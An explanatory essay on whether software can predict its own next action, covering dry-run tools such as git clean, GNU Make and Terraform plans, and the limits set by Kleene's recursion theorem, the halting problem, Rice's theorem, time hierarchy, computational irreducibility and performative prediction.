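# Should a program that can describe its next action be trusted? Self-prediction in software and its limits

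## What does it mean for a program to say what it is about to do?

Many programs can describe what they will do before they do it. A backup tool prints the files it would copy, an installer lists the folders it would change, and a chatbot with access to a mailbox writes that it will archive last month's newsletters. People use these descriptions to decide whether to let the program go ahead, often when the action would be hard to undo.

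Here, a self-description is any output that describes what the program producing it is, what it will do, or what it will not do. The output may be as simple as the program's own text or a notice its author included. A self-prediction is a self-description that states a future action or output of the same program, so that someone can later score it as right or wrong.

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python. A program called a compiler translates C into machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor can carry out, or execute, directly. Input is whatever reaches the program from outside, such as a keystroke, the contents of a file, the time on the clock or a reply from a distant server. The same code can do different things with different input, so predicting a program's next action always involves both its code and its input.

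A language model is an unusual kind of program. It is a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers) trained to continue text, and it answers questions about itself the same way it answers questions about the French Revolution. When it is connected to tools that let its outputs act on files, websites or other systems, it becomes an agent. Many models also write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act.

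### Four kinds of self-description

Suppose a small program, "the cleaner", deletes files from a folder if their names end in .tmp and nobody has changed them for thirty days. It could describe itself in four ways, which differ in how the description is connected to the deletion that follows.

The fullest description of the cleaning program is its source code, which loops through the folder, tests each file's name and date, and deletes the files that pass both tests. This description is tied to the program's behaviour as closely as possible, because the machine executes the code itself or a compiler's translation of it. But the code doesn't list the files it will delete today. The folder's owner has to work that out herself, and if the program had a million lines, she couldn't do it by reading them.

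A dry run is a mode in which a program lists the actions it would take without taking them. For example, a program that cleans up files goes through its usual loop and tests, but prints each file's name at the point where it would delete the file. If the same tests choose the files in both modes, the list should match what a real run would delete.

The author can also write a declaration, for example "removes old temporary files and never touches documents". The cleaner may print this sentence every time it starts, but it does so without working out what it will delete, and would print the same sentence even if next month's version deleted the whole folder. Whether the declaration matches the action depends on the author's care and honesty, unless something outside the program, such as the operating system, enforces it.

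If an agent replaces the cleaner and is told to tidy the folder, it might write that it will delete three old temporary files and leave everything else alone. This is a learned verbal report. The model generates the sentence from patterns learned in training, then generates the delete commands with that sentence as part of its input. The sentence therefore influences the commands, but no line of code makes them match, so we have to measure how often they do by running the agent many times. The chain of thought is also a learned verbal report, but the model writes it on the way to the action, so it may have more influence on what comes next.

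These kinds mix in practice. For example, an agent could call the cleaner's dry run and paste the resulting list into its reply. The list would then be as trustworthy as the dry run, but the sentence the agent wrote around it would not be.

### How the list can be false

Suppose the owner does a dry run of the cleaner, reads a list of three files, and then starts the deletion. The list can turn out wrong because the program lacked information, because something changed after the dry run, or because the program misreported what it would delete.

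Ignorance means that the program could not compute the answer at the time. The cleaner may also have a rule to delete a file only if a remote server confirms that a copy exists, and the server may not respond until the real run. Or it may call a user-supplied script to judge each file, and the script may still be running an hour later. (No general method can tell in every case whether such a script will ever stop, which is the halting problem.) Ignorance does little harm when the list marks the gap, with a line such as "report.tmp: cannot tell", but it does more harm when the cleaner leaves the file off the list, because the owner will assume that the file will be kept.

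Drift means that the world changed between the listing and the deletion. Suppose another program unpacks an archive and adds a .tmp file dated last year to the folder. The cleaner deletes it, as its rule requires, even though the file wasn't on the list. Drift can also happen without a second program, because a file that was an hour short of thirty days old at the time of the listing may cross the line before the deletion. Saving the list and deleting only those files protects any file that wasn't listed, but a smaller problem remains, since somebody may meanwhile have saved new work under one of the listed names. To prevent that loss, the cleaner can also record what each file looked like and stop if it no longer matches.

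A misreport occurs when the code that lists the files to be deleted doesn't match the code that deletes them. For example, a programmer might extend the deletion routine to cover .bak files but forget to update the listing routine. The list would then omit the .bak files, even though both routines work as written and the folder's contents don't change between listing and deletion.

Misreporting an action is an ordinary kind of bug. Git, a program that keeps successive versions of a project's files, has a command, `git clean`, that removes files Git does not track. Its `-n` option performs a dry run, which shows what the command would remove. According to an entry in Git's change history, the command used to delete folders recursively but print only the name of the topmost one. In the entry's example, a folder survived because it contained another Git repository, but two of its subfolders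 were deleted without being reported. The fix was a single recursive function used for both the dry run and the real deletion. Zoltan Klinger is credited in Git's authorship record with lines of that function, dated January 2013.

A preview can still be wrong even when it shares code with the real run. When the function in Git's source reaches a folder that it should remove, the real run calls the operating system's removal command and checks the result, while the dry run sets the result to success without attempting the removal. If the operating system refuses the real request, perhaps because of a permission setting, the user gets a warning instead of the deletion that the preview listed. The preview lacks information that no rewriting of the listing code could supply, because the only complete test of whether a deletion will succeed is to attempt it.

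According to the manual for rsync, a file-copying tool, the itemised list of changes is supposed to be identical in a dry run and in the real run that follows, "barring intentional trickery and system call failures", and any other difference counts as a bug. That seems about as strong a promise as developers can make about a dry run. It covers only the itemised list, and other output, such as the progress display, may differ.

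### A dry run that runs things: GNU Make

GNU Make builds software by following a makefile, which lists the dependencies between files and gives a recipe, a few lines of commands, for updating each one. The option `-n`, or `--dry-run`, prints the recipes that Make would run. According to the options summary in GNU's manual, Make does not execute them, "except in certain circumstances".

The circumstances matter. As GNU documents, `-n` has no effect on recipe lines that begin with a plus sign or that contain the expression `$(MAKE)`, and Make still runs any recipe needed to update an included makefile. (CheriBSD, which has a different version of make, documents the same exception for the plus sign.)

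The `$(MAKE)` rule exists because large projects often keep a separate makefile in each subfolder. The top-level recipe enters the subfolder and starts a second copy of Make there. The first copy cannot list what the second would do without starting it, so if it only printed that line, the list would omit the subfolder's recipes. Instead, it executes the line and passes the `-n` option down, and the second copy prints its recipes without running them.

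Make executes the whole line, even during a dry run. If a recipe line deletes a folder called build and then calls `$(MAKE)`, a dry run deletes the folder. Users have run into milder versions of this problem. In a thread about dry runs that had side effects, Wheeler (2022), in *GNU Make bug report*, supported expanding the warning in the option summary to mention side effects from output redirection (the shell notation that sends a command's output into a file, overwriting what was there). He called this "a pretty important exception".

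Make treats makefiles similarly. If a makefile is out of date and there is a rule for regenerating it, GNU Make regenerates it even under `-n`, because an old makefile would give the wrong list for everything else. A user can prevent this by naming the makefile as a target, in which case Make prints a list based on the existing file, which may be out of date. In both cases, the designers chose by default to make the preview correct rather than guarantee that it changes nothing.

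A dry run of several steps has to model the changes that earlier steps would make, or it will get the later steps wrong. Makholm (2001), in *GNU make suggestion*, set up three files, where the first depended on the second and the second on the third, and the third was the newest. A real run would rebuild the second file and then, because the second was now newer, the first. But `make -n` in GNU make 3.77 printed only the command for the second file. The dry run had not rebuilt that file, so it kept its old date and the first file appeared to be up to date. Makholm wrote that he had used the option many times on C and C++ projects without noticing that the final step was missing from the output. He found that the make program of Digital UNIX avoided the problem by simulating the change of date.

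### A plan kept and a plan made again: Terraform

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, creates and changes servers, networks and other rented computing equipment to match a written configuration. Its plan command reads the equipment's current state, compares it with the configuration and lists the changes needed to make the equipment match. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes two ways to use it. By default, the command produces a speculative plan, which describes the changes without any commitment to apply them. With the `-out` option, it saves the plan to a file that Terraform can execute later.

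According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, running apply without a plan file makes Terraform create a new plan, show it and ask for approval. Running apply with a saved plan file makes Terraform perform the operations in that file without asking. So if an engineer studies a speculative plan on Monday and runs the plain apply command on Tuesday, Terraform creates a new plan, which may differ from the one she studied. HashiCorp warns that other changes in the meantime can alter the final effect, and advises checking the final plan again. If she has switched on automatic approval, Terraform carries out the new plan without anyone reading it first.

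Much like the careful cleaner, Terraform checks whether a saved plan is out of date before applying it. It keeps a record of the equipment it manages and gives each new version of the record a higher serial number. A reply in kansberry's forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that the plan file stores the record's serial number and an identifier for the whole series of records. Both must match the latest record when someone applies the plan, or Terraform stops with an error. The check compares records and does not inspect the equipment, so if a colleague alters a server by hand through the cloud provider's website, the record stays the same and the plan still passes. A saved plan therefore fixes which operations Terraform will attempt, but gives a weaker assurance about the state of the equipment when they run.

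A Terraform plan also marks values that can't be known until it is applied. In the example in HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the configuration asks for a randomly generated name, and the plan shows "(known after apply)" in place of the name. Applying the plan produced the name apt-zebra. The machine-readable version of the plan has a separate field for such values, so that a program that checks plans can distinguish a value that will be absent from one that is not yet known.

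### Two questions about trust

Later in the same tutorial, the reader changes one secret value in the configuration and generates a new plan. It lists one object to add and one to destroy, because Terraform cannot change that object in place and has to delete it and make another. The plan is accurate, and the object is only a random name, so losing it does no harm. If the object were a database of customer records, the same accurate plan would be a reason to stop.

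So whether to trust a program that describes its next action depends on two questions. The first is whether the description is true and complete. A list of three files to be deleted can be right about all three and still omit a fourth. The second is whether the action is acceptable, which depends on what the owner of the folder or database wants. You can't learn that by comparing the list with the files that were later deleted. With Terraform's saved plans, the second question should be settled before anyone runs the apply command. HashiCorp treats passing in the plan file as approval, so whoever passes it in should already have read it.

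Whether a program correctly predicts what it will do is a separate question from whether to let it run. Someone with a full backup of a folder can reasonably let a cleaner program run without checking the list of files it will delete. Without a backup, even a perfectly accurate list may include a file the user needs, such as her thesis.

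## Can a program always work out what it will do before it does it?

No program can do this in every case, even though a program can obtain its complete code and run or analyse it like any other. One obstacle is that a program can use a forecast of its own action to choose a different one. Another is the time a forecast takes. Both limits apply to general methods, which have to work for every program, and many particular programs can still be predicted.

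### A program can obtain its own text

The easiest way for a program to get its own code is to open the file that holds it. But suppose it can't read files. It might seem that the program would then have to carry a copy of its text inside itself, that the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. These two lines of Python avoid the problem:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
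```

When run, this two-line program prints its own code exactly. The first line stores a template with a gap in it, which Python writes as `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. One copy of the template is enough because it is both the layout and the text that goes into the gap.

The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this trick works for any task, and not only for printing. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states the result, the second recursion theorem, as follows. Take any program p that expects two inputs. Then there is a program p\* that expects one input and satisfies

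p\*(d) = p(p\*, d) for every input d.

A programmer can write p as if its first input will be the program's own text, and the theorem provides a program p\* for which that is true. *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) similarly explains that the theorem lets a programmer write a program as if its full text were already available.

The proof constructs p\* using a specialiser, a program that takes a two-input program q and a value v and returns spec(q, v), a one-input program that runs q with v as its first input. Let r be the program that receives q and d, computes spec(q, q), and runs p on that text and d. Let p\* be spec(r, r). Running p\* on d then amounts to running r on r and d, so r computes spec(r, r), which is p\*, and runs p on p\* and d.

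If p returns its first input, p\* prints its own text. If p compares its two inputs, p\* prints 1 when given its own text and 0 otherwise. Jones shows that the construction works even in a tiny language without loops or tests, in which every program finishes in a fixed number of steps however long its input is.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Kleene's program informally as one that "knows its own index (source code)". Here, "knows" means only that the program has its source code available as data. It still has to work out what the code will do, as does the owner reading the file cleaner's source code.

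### The contrary program

Suppose a company sells a function called `predict`. It takes the text of any program, always returns an answer, and is supposedly always right about whether that program will delete a file called draft.tmp. A customer writes this:

```
def contrary():
    me = my_own_text()
    if predict(me) == "delete":
        keep("draft.tmp")
    else:
        delete("draft.tmp")
```

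The recursion theorem guarantees that the program can fetch its own text. The program keeps the file if `predict` returns "delete" and deletes it if `predict` returns "keep". The forecast is wrong either way, so no function can have all the properties the company advertised. This happens even though nothing is random, no information is missing, and no other program interferes with the folder between the forecast and the action.

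The usual proof that the halting problem is undecidable has the same form. Suppose that a function `halts` always correctly reports whether a program eventually stops, and consider a program that does the opposite of the report:

```
def contrary_about_stopping():
    if halts(my_own_text()):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

This program runs forever if `halts` reports that it stops, and stops if `halts` reports that it runs forever. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist. People usually credit the proof to Alan Turing, whose 1936–37 paper established closely related results, including one about whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. The name "halting problem" and the present wording date from the 1950s.

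In *A Turing test for free will*, physicist Seth Lloyd (2012) applied the argument to decisions. He argued that a decision-making process can be completely deterministic and still be unpredictable, even to the decider. His deciders are programs that receive a problem and answer yes, answer no, or never answer. No algorithm can correctly report which of the three will happen for every decider and every problem. Lloyd notes that this result still holds if the deciders use chance, or even quantum mechanics.

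The contrary program defeats the predictor it contains, but a predictor it does not run may well be right about it. Suppose `predict` returns "delete" for `contrary`. Someone else can run `predict`, read that answer and correctly forecast the opposite. Her method isn't perfect either, because a new contrary program could contain her whole procedure. So every predictor that always answers gets some program wrong, but no single program makes every predictor wrong. For example, a predictor that answers "delete" for all programs and one that answers "keep" for all programs are both worthless, but one of them is right about `contrary`, because it either deletes the file or keeps it.

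The contrary program also has to receive the forecast before it acts. The file cleaner never reads a forecast of its own deletions, so this particular problem doesn't arise for it. A program that followed its forecast would make the forecast true.

### Rice's theorem: "never deletes a protected file"

People who run a program often need only one assurance about what it will do, for instance that it will never delete a protected file. For many programs, this is easier to settle than predicting everything the program will do. But Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no method can settle it for every program.

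Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes. "Prints the square of its input" is a semantic property, but "contains the word delete" is not, because it depends on the program's text. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. If deletions count as part of what a program computes, "never deletes a protected file" is a non-trivial semantic property.

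The proof shows that a perfect checker for this property would also solve the halting problem. Suppose that `never_deletes_protected` takes the text of any program and always returns the correct yes or no. Somebody now asks whether a certain program a ever stops when it runs on input i. To find out, we write a new program around a:

```
def trap():
    simulate(a, i)          # record a's deletions, do not perform them
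    delete("thesis.doc")    # a protected file
```

If a stops on input i, the simulation ends and `trap` deletes the thesis. If a never stops, `trap` never reaches its second line, and it deletes nothing because the simulation only records deletions. So `trap` deletes a protected file exactly when a stops on i, and we could use the checker's verdict on `trap` to determine whether a stops on i. The checker needs only the text of `trap`, so nobody has to run it and risk the thesis. But a and i could be any program and any input, and no algorithm can settle the halting question for all of them, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

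The same construction covers every other non-trivial semantic property. Choose a property that a program looping forever and doing nothing lacks, and replace the deletion with a program that has it. (The endless loop does have the property "never deletes a protected file", which is why the proof above really works with the opposite property, "deletes a protected file at some point".)

Therefore, no tool can correctly check declarations such as "never touches documents" for every program. Any checker that accepts all programs must sometimes reject a harmless program, pass a harmful one or give no result. Claims that the alignment of AI systems is undecidable are based on this theorem, so they too apply to checking all programs, not to checking any particular one. The theorem also doesn't cover facts about a program's text. A tool can easily check whether the text contains a delete command,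 although the program may never run it.

### What the theorems leave possible

It is easier to confirm that a program stops than that it never will. If it stops, anyone can confirm this by running it and waiting, but a program that hasn't stopped after an hour may stop in the next minute or never. The same difficulty arises in checking whether a program will delete the protected file. Someone can run the program on a copy of the folder, and if the thesis disappears from the copy, she knows that the program can delete it. If the thesis is still there, she knows only that the program has not deleted it so far, with that input.

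A predictor may also answer "I don't know". `contrary` can make a prediction of "delete" or "keep" wrong by doing the opposite, but nothing it does can make "I don't know" wrong. A predictor that is allowed this answer can therefore be right every time it gives a definite one. Lloyd writes that a decider who has to forecast her own decisions must at least sometimes either answer incorrectly or admit that she doesn't know. The cleaner's line "report.tmp: cannot tell" is an admission of this kind. A predictor that always answered "I don't know" would be useless, so it also matters how often a predictor gives a definite answer.

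Lloyd cites work by other researchers which suggests that a good predictor may seldom fail to answer in some settings. Better and better algorithms can approach lower failure rates, and relatively few short programs run for a very long time and then stop. The share of programs that are predictable without running them depends on how we weight the infinitely many programs there are, so the claim people sometimes make, that almost none are, has no meaning until someone specifies a weighting. Suppose a programming language has 100 characters, and that a command to stop, followed by a marker that turns the rest of the text into a comment, takes ten of them. Then at least one in 100^10 texts of any given length, from ten characters up, begins this way and is trivially predictable. That share is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as programs get longer. More importantly, programmers don't pick programs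 at random but try to write ones whose behaviour they can follow, with mixed success.

Finally, one can prove facts about a particular program from its text. In an online forum debate about whether an AI could predict its own decisions, one participant maintained that it would always have to run its code to find out. Another replied with an agent whose decision procedure starts roughly like this:

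```
def decide(surroundings):
    if under_water(surroundings):
        return SELF_DESTRUCT
    return complicated_decision(surroundings)
```

Anyone who reads the code, including the agent itself if it can analyse code, can tell that the agent will choose to self-destruct if the check reports water. This holds even if the complicated part is impossible to analyse or runs forever, because the agent never reaches it. The proof assumes that the check returns an answer and that the agent hasn't rewritten its own code in the meantime.

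The first participant objected that such a response would be a reflex and not a decision, much as people don't decide to die when something crushes their brain. This seems to save the claim by redefining "decision" to exclude anything predictable, which makes it true by definition that no decision is predictable. Someone standing next to the agent with a bucket of water wants to know what the agent will do, whether or not it counts as a decision, and the code determines that.

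The forum example also shows that it can be easy to work out what an agent will do in one situation, such as under water, even if no one can work out what it will do in every situation. Many of the questions people ask before running a program are similarly narrow, since they concern one file or one command.

### Finite memory

Turing's argument assumes a machine that can always get more memory. Real computers can't, and this changes the result. A machine's state at a given moment is the contents of its memory and its place in the program. A deterministic machine with a fixed amount of memory and no new input has only finitely many states, so if it doesn't stop, it must eventually return to an earlier one. From then on it repeats the same cycle forever, because the same state always leads to the same next state.

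The halting problem is decidable for machines with finite memory. An observer with a larger computer can run the program until it stops or has taken more steps than the machine has states. If it passes that number of steps, it will never stop. The observer can use the same procedure to check whether the program ever deletes a protected file. This still works if the program takes outside input, but the observer then has to follow every input that could arrive at each state, which is more work but still finite.

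But even a small memory has an enormous number of possible contents. One kilobyte, less than a page of text like this would occupy, is 1,024 bytes, or 8,192 bits. Each bit has two possible values, so the memory alone has 2^8192 possible contents, or about 10^2466. A program could use its kilobyte as a counter, run through nearly all of those patterns, and only then delete the thesis. A computer that followed a billion billion steps per second would need more than 10^2400 years to reach the deletion.

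At the other extreme, Lloyd gives the example of a thermostat with two states, "too cold" and "OK". Anyone can predict it completely. Most useful programs lie between the thermostat and the worst case for their memory. Many of them stop or repeat themselves after a manageable number of steps, which gives an observer the answer early, but having finite memory doesn't guarantee that a program will do so.

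A machine can't avoid this limit by predicting itself. Suppose a predictor were always right about every program that fits into a kilobyte, and were small enough to leave a little of that kilobyte free. The few extra lines needed to build the contrary program, which does the opposite of the prediction, would fit into the free space, and the predictor would be wrong about a program it was supposed to handle. So a perfect predictor for all one-kilobyte programs needs roughly a kilobyte or more itself. Predicting everything a machine might do therefore requires an observer outside the machine with more memory than the machine has.

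### How much a prediction costs

A correct prediction is of little use if it arrives after the action. Lloyd also considers this problem, by giving his deciders a deadline. A decider may take at most T steps, where T depends on the length of the decider's description and the length of the problem, and if it hasn't answered by then, its answer counts as no. Every decision is therefore predictable in principle, since one can run the decider until the deadline and see the result. Lloyd asked whether a general method could always predict the decision within the same deadline.

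The proof that it can't uses a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Number all the deciders, so that the number of a decider can itself serve as a problem. Let f(d, k) be the answer that decider d gives to problem k by the deadline. Suppose some method computes f by the same deadline. Now define

g(k) = the opposite of f(k, k).

If f meets the deadline, g does too, so g is one of the deciders and has a number, say n. Since f is correct about every decider, g's answer to problem n must be f(n, n), but g is defined to give the opposite answer. This is a contradiction, so no method computes f by the deadline.

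This is the contrary program again, now with a time limit. The sketch ignores the few steps g spends copying its input and reversing the answer, which a full proof has to allow for. The careful version is the time hierarchy theorem, according to which computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give an example for Turing machines, the simple abstract computers used in such proofs. Some functions can be computed in on the order of n² log² n steps for an input of length n, but no machine computes them in on the order of n² steps.

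Lloyd draws a stronger moral in places than the proof supports. "You can't short cut the decision making process", he writes, and anyone who wants to know the decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did. Consider this decider:

```
repeat 1,000,000,000 times:
    do nothing
answer "no"
```

A reader can predict this decider's answer in a few seconds, and so can a simple program that looks for idle loops and skips them. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a method that is both correct and fast for every decider. It guarantees only that each correct general method is slow on some deciders. Lloyd writes elsewhere that a general method "must sometimes take longer" than the decider. He also suggests that predictors must do as much work as deciders on average, but the argument doesn't establish this, because it only constructs individual hard cases.

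Like idle loops, fixed decisions are an exception. Any fixed decision can be predicted very quickly by a program that just prints the right answer, though finding out which answer to print may be hard. Zwirn and Delahaye make this point about finite computations generally. They also recall the linear speed-up theorem, which says that any Turing machine's job can be done by another Turing machine in, for example, a hundredth of the steps, plus the time needed to read the input. The faster machine uses a larger set of symbols so that it can combine many small steps into one. A predictor can therefore be faster than any single decider by a constant factor.

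General-purpose simulators have much less room for improvement. A universal machine can run any program it receives. According to Zwirn and Delahaye, nobody can speed up such a machine by more than a factor on the order of log² n, because a larger speedup would also speed up every program it runs, contradicting the time hierarchy theorem. The claim that there are no shortcuts is therefore right about predictors that run whatever program they receive. They can't be much faster than the programs themselves, though a predictor that recognises a particular pattern can be.

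Lloyd gives an everyday example of the second kind. For years he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe for lunch. He would study the menu at length, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order, without simulating his brain and with far less effort than he spent deciding.

### A program that simulates itself

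Lloyd also asks what happens when a decider has to answer questions about her own decisions, and concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". For prediction by full simulation, where a program works through every one of its own steps in order, a stronger and simpler statement holds. A program cannot finish such a simulation before its first action. Suppose that it did, and that its first action came at step n:

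1. The simulation covers the program's whole run up to and including the first action, which is n steps.
2. Simulating one step takes at least one step, so the simulation takes at least n steps.
3. But the simulation was over before step n, so it took at most n − 1 steps, which is a contradiction.

One can also see this as a regress. If the program begins by simulating itself, the simulated program does too, and so does the program inside that one, and none of them ever reaches the action.

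The proof still allows self-simulation. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, used Kleene's recursion theorem to prove that a universe could contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including itself. He assumes that a computer could calculate everything measurable in that universe, and that the universe has room for a general-purpose computer whose memory can grow as needed. But an observer watching the simulation would eventually notice that it ran more slowly than the universe around her. It would show events late, so she couldn't use it to find out what happens next.

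Layers of self-simulation can also make a program very slow. Jones describes a program built with Kleene's construction to calculate n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. At each stage the program ran its own text through an interpreter, a program that executes other programs, so the interpreter ended up interpreting itself n levels deep. The running time grew exponentially with n, whereas an ordinary program's running time is proportional to n. The researchers extended the language so that a program could get its own text from the interpreter already running it and use that same interpreter to run any program it needed. This removed the nested interpreters and made the running time proportional to n.

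All this concerns full simulation, which programs usually don't need. A file cleaner that saves a list of files and then deletes only those files has worked out its deletions before making any of them. This doesn't contradict the three-line proof, because the listing stage works out only which files to delete and doesn't simulate itself. Dry runs in general avoid the regress in the same way, by leaving themselves out of the preview. Making the list first adds only modest work, at worst about as much as going through the folder a second time.

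### Computational irreducibility

The theorems discussed so far show that hard cases exist, but not whether ordinary systems are among them. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, proposed that many are. He called a system computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to go through all n. His standard examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and a fixed rule sets its next colour based on its current colour and its neighbours' colours. Each rule can be stated in one line, but some produce patterns that look so irregular that nobody has found a formula for a distant row.

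Many processes have shortcuts. A program that adds up the numbers from 1 to a billion takes about a billion steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,000,500,000,000, almost at once. Krumm and Müller (2021) note in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas giant from Kepler's laws without tracking the molecules of the gas. Wolfram proposes that many other processes have no such shortcut.

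If he is right, irreducibility limits prediction in a way that the time hierarchy theorem can't establish. The theorem produces a specially constructed decider that some general method is slow to predict. Irreducibility would apply to systems that nobody designed to be hard to predict, and to each one individually. Even a predictor designed for a single program containing an irreducible process would have to do as much computation as that process does.

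But it is a conjecture, and for a long time it had no exact definition. The obvious definition requires every program that computes a row of the automaton to pass through all the earlier rows. Zwirn and Delahaye explain why this fails. A program could compute a slightly altered version of every row and repair only the last one. It would never pass through the true intermediate rows, but nobody would call it a shortcut. Their definition therefore allows for approximations. Roughly, a function f is irreducible if every way of computing f(n) has to pass through something close to f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1). With this definition, they could prove that no computation of an irreducible system's nth state is faster than the simulation.

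We don't yet know which systems satisfy the definition. *Explaining Emergence* (2023), which uses the same kind of definition, lists "possible candidates" for irreducibility, and Krumm and Müller remark that it is unclear how many functions qualify. Irreducibility may also belong partly to the description rather than the system, since *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) refers to earlier work in which it seemed to depend on how one represents the problem. Krumm and Müller also make a related conjecture that a universal machine can typically reproduce another program's output only by some form of step-by-step simulation, however long it takes. They could not settle the conjecture, and they allow that some programs have "obvious inefficiencies" that a universal machine could skip.

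So a program's behaviour isn't necessarily irreducible just because it is complicated or because nobody has found a shortcut yet. Even if it is proved irreducible, some of what the program will do may still be predictable. Suppose the cleaner used an irreducible calculation to choose which old temporary files to delete. Nobody could get the exact list faster than by doing the calculation. But if the cleaner checks that a file's name ends in .tmp immediately before every deletion, anyone can tell that it won't delete thesis.doc, whatever the calculation produces.

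### Programs that learn

The arguments above treat a program's text as fixed. Some programs change as they run, and Kleene's theorem gives them only their current text. Suppose a new version of the cleaner moves files to a recycling bin, records which ones the owner restores, and uses that record to adjust its rule for choosing files. What it will delete next March depends on its rule at that time, which depends on what she restores between now and then. Even with its complete current code and unlimited computing time, the cleaner could still lack this information.

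To predict its later actions, the cleaner would have to predict the owner's choices, the rule it will learn from them, and the files it will apply that rule to. Its own actions also affect what it learns, because she can restore only files it has removed. If its forecast of April's deletions is slightly wrong, it may also be wrong about what she restores in April, and then about the rule for May.

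A program that can predict its inputs can still have reason to learn from them, though people who discuss this problem sometimes say otherwise. The cleaner might predict with fair confidence that the owner will restore some of her photographs, but it would still have to learn which ones. It can also make conditional predictions. If its learning procedure is deterministic, it can run the procedure on an imagined month of restorations and report exactly what rule would result.

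The designer can also limit what learning can change. Learning could adjust the scores that rank files for deletion, while a separate routine that learning can't alter blocks the removal of any protected file. Nobody could then say which temporary files the cleaner will delete next March, but one could say now that it won't delete the protected files, provided that the routine is correct and every deletion passes through it.

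## What happens when a program acts on its own prediction?

A prediction can change the action it describes. When an agent writes that it will probably delete draft.tmp, the sentence may make the deletion more likely or less likely. Suppose that a program receives a number p, the predicted probability that it will delete the file, and then acts. Let r(p) be the probability that it deletes the file after receiving p. This r is the program's response function. The prediction is true only if

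p = r(p).

A value of p that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, meaning the prediction is still true after the program receives it. A single run can't show whether a prediction of 70% was right, because the program either deletes the file or keeps it. Someone has to run the program many times with the same prediction and count the deletions.

### Yes-or-no predictions

The simplest case allows only two predictions, "keep" (p = 0) and "delete" (p = 1), and only programs that don't use chance.

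| Program | After "keep" | After "delete" | True predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | deletes | keeps | none |
| Conforming | keeps | deletes | both |
| Indifferent | deletes | deletes | "delete" |

Any prediction given to the contrary program is self-defeating, which is what the proof about the function `predict` relied on. Any prediction given to the conforming program is self-fulfilling. The indifferent program ignores what it receives, so predicting it is no harder than if it had received nothing. (Another indifferent program always keeps the file.)

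Both kinds of feedback are common outside software. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and fill it up. A video site may predict that a visitor will like a video and display it prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it.

The careful file cleaner, which deletes only the files on its saved list, is a conforming program. Its list normally predicts the deletions correctly because the program follows it.

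### Predictions with probabilities

Now let the prediction be any probability, and suppose that

r(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

This program usually acts against its prediction. It deletes the file in 90% of runs after receiving 0 and in 30% of runs after receiving 1. For a prediction p, the deletion rate is 0.9 − 0.6p. The fixed point is where p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5625, so a program that receives a prediction of 56.25% deletes the file in 56.25% of runs.

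Someone who didn't know the formula could find this number by trial and correction. She might first give the program a prediction of 0.9 and observe deletions in 36% of runs. She then gives it 0.36 and observes 68.4%, gives it 0.684 and observes about 49%, and so on. Each prediction is 0.6 times as far from the fixed point as the one before, and on the opposite side, so her predictions settle at 0.5625. But this method doesn't always work. If r(p) = 1 − p, the fixed point is 0.5, and someone who starts at 0.9 will alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

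Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar condition for machine learning models that developers repeatedly retrain on data their predictions have influenced. Under certain assumptions about how the developers measure error, the retraining settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the model. (Language models raise a related difficulty, since fine-tuning a model to predict itself can change the behaviour it has to predict.)

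The example has a fixed point because r is continuous, which means roughly that one can draw its graph without lifting the pencil. Every continuous response function has at least one. To see why, let d(p) = r(p) − p, the amount by which the true probability exceeds the prediction:

1. At p = 0, d is zero or positive, because r(0) can't be less than 0.
2. At p = 1, d is zero or negative, because r(1) can't be more than 1.
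3. A continuous function that goes from zero or above to zero or below must equal zero somewhere, and at that point r(p) = p.

### Public forecasts

Economists and social scientists worked on this problem before programmers did. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because a forecast published with authority would change the economy it was about. In 1954, three researchers answered him with the fixed-point argument. Grunberg and Modigliani applied it to prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon applied it to election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the expected winner or towards the underdog. They concluded that a forecaster can in principle publish a prediction that comes true after everyone has read it, if people's response varies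 continuously with the prediction.

The argument shows that such a prediction exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that a forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe her. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that, in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

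Continuity is also open to challenge. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues that Simon misapplied the theorem and that his proof depends mainly on assumptions about society rather than on mathematics. In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, John Barrow objected that the theorem can't apply to discrete systems such as choices.

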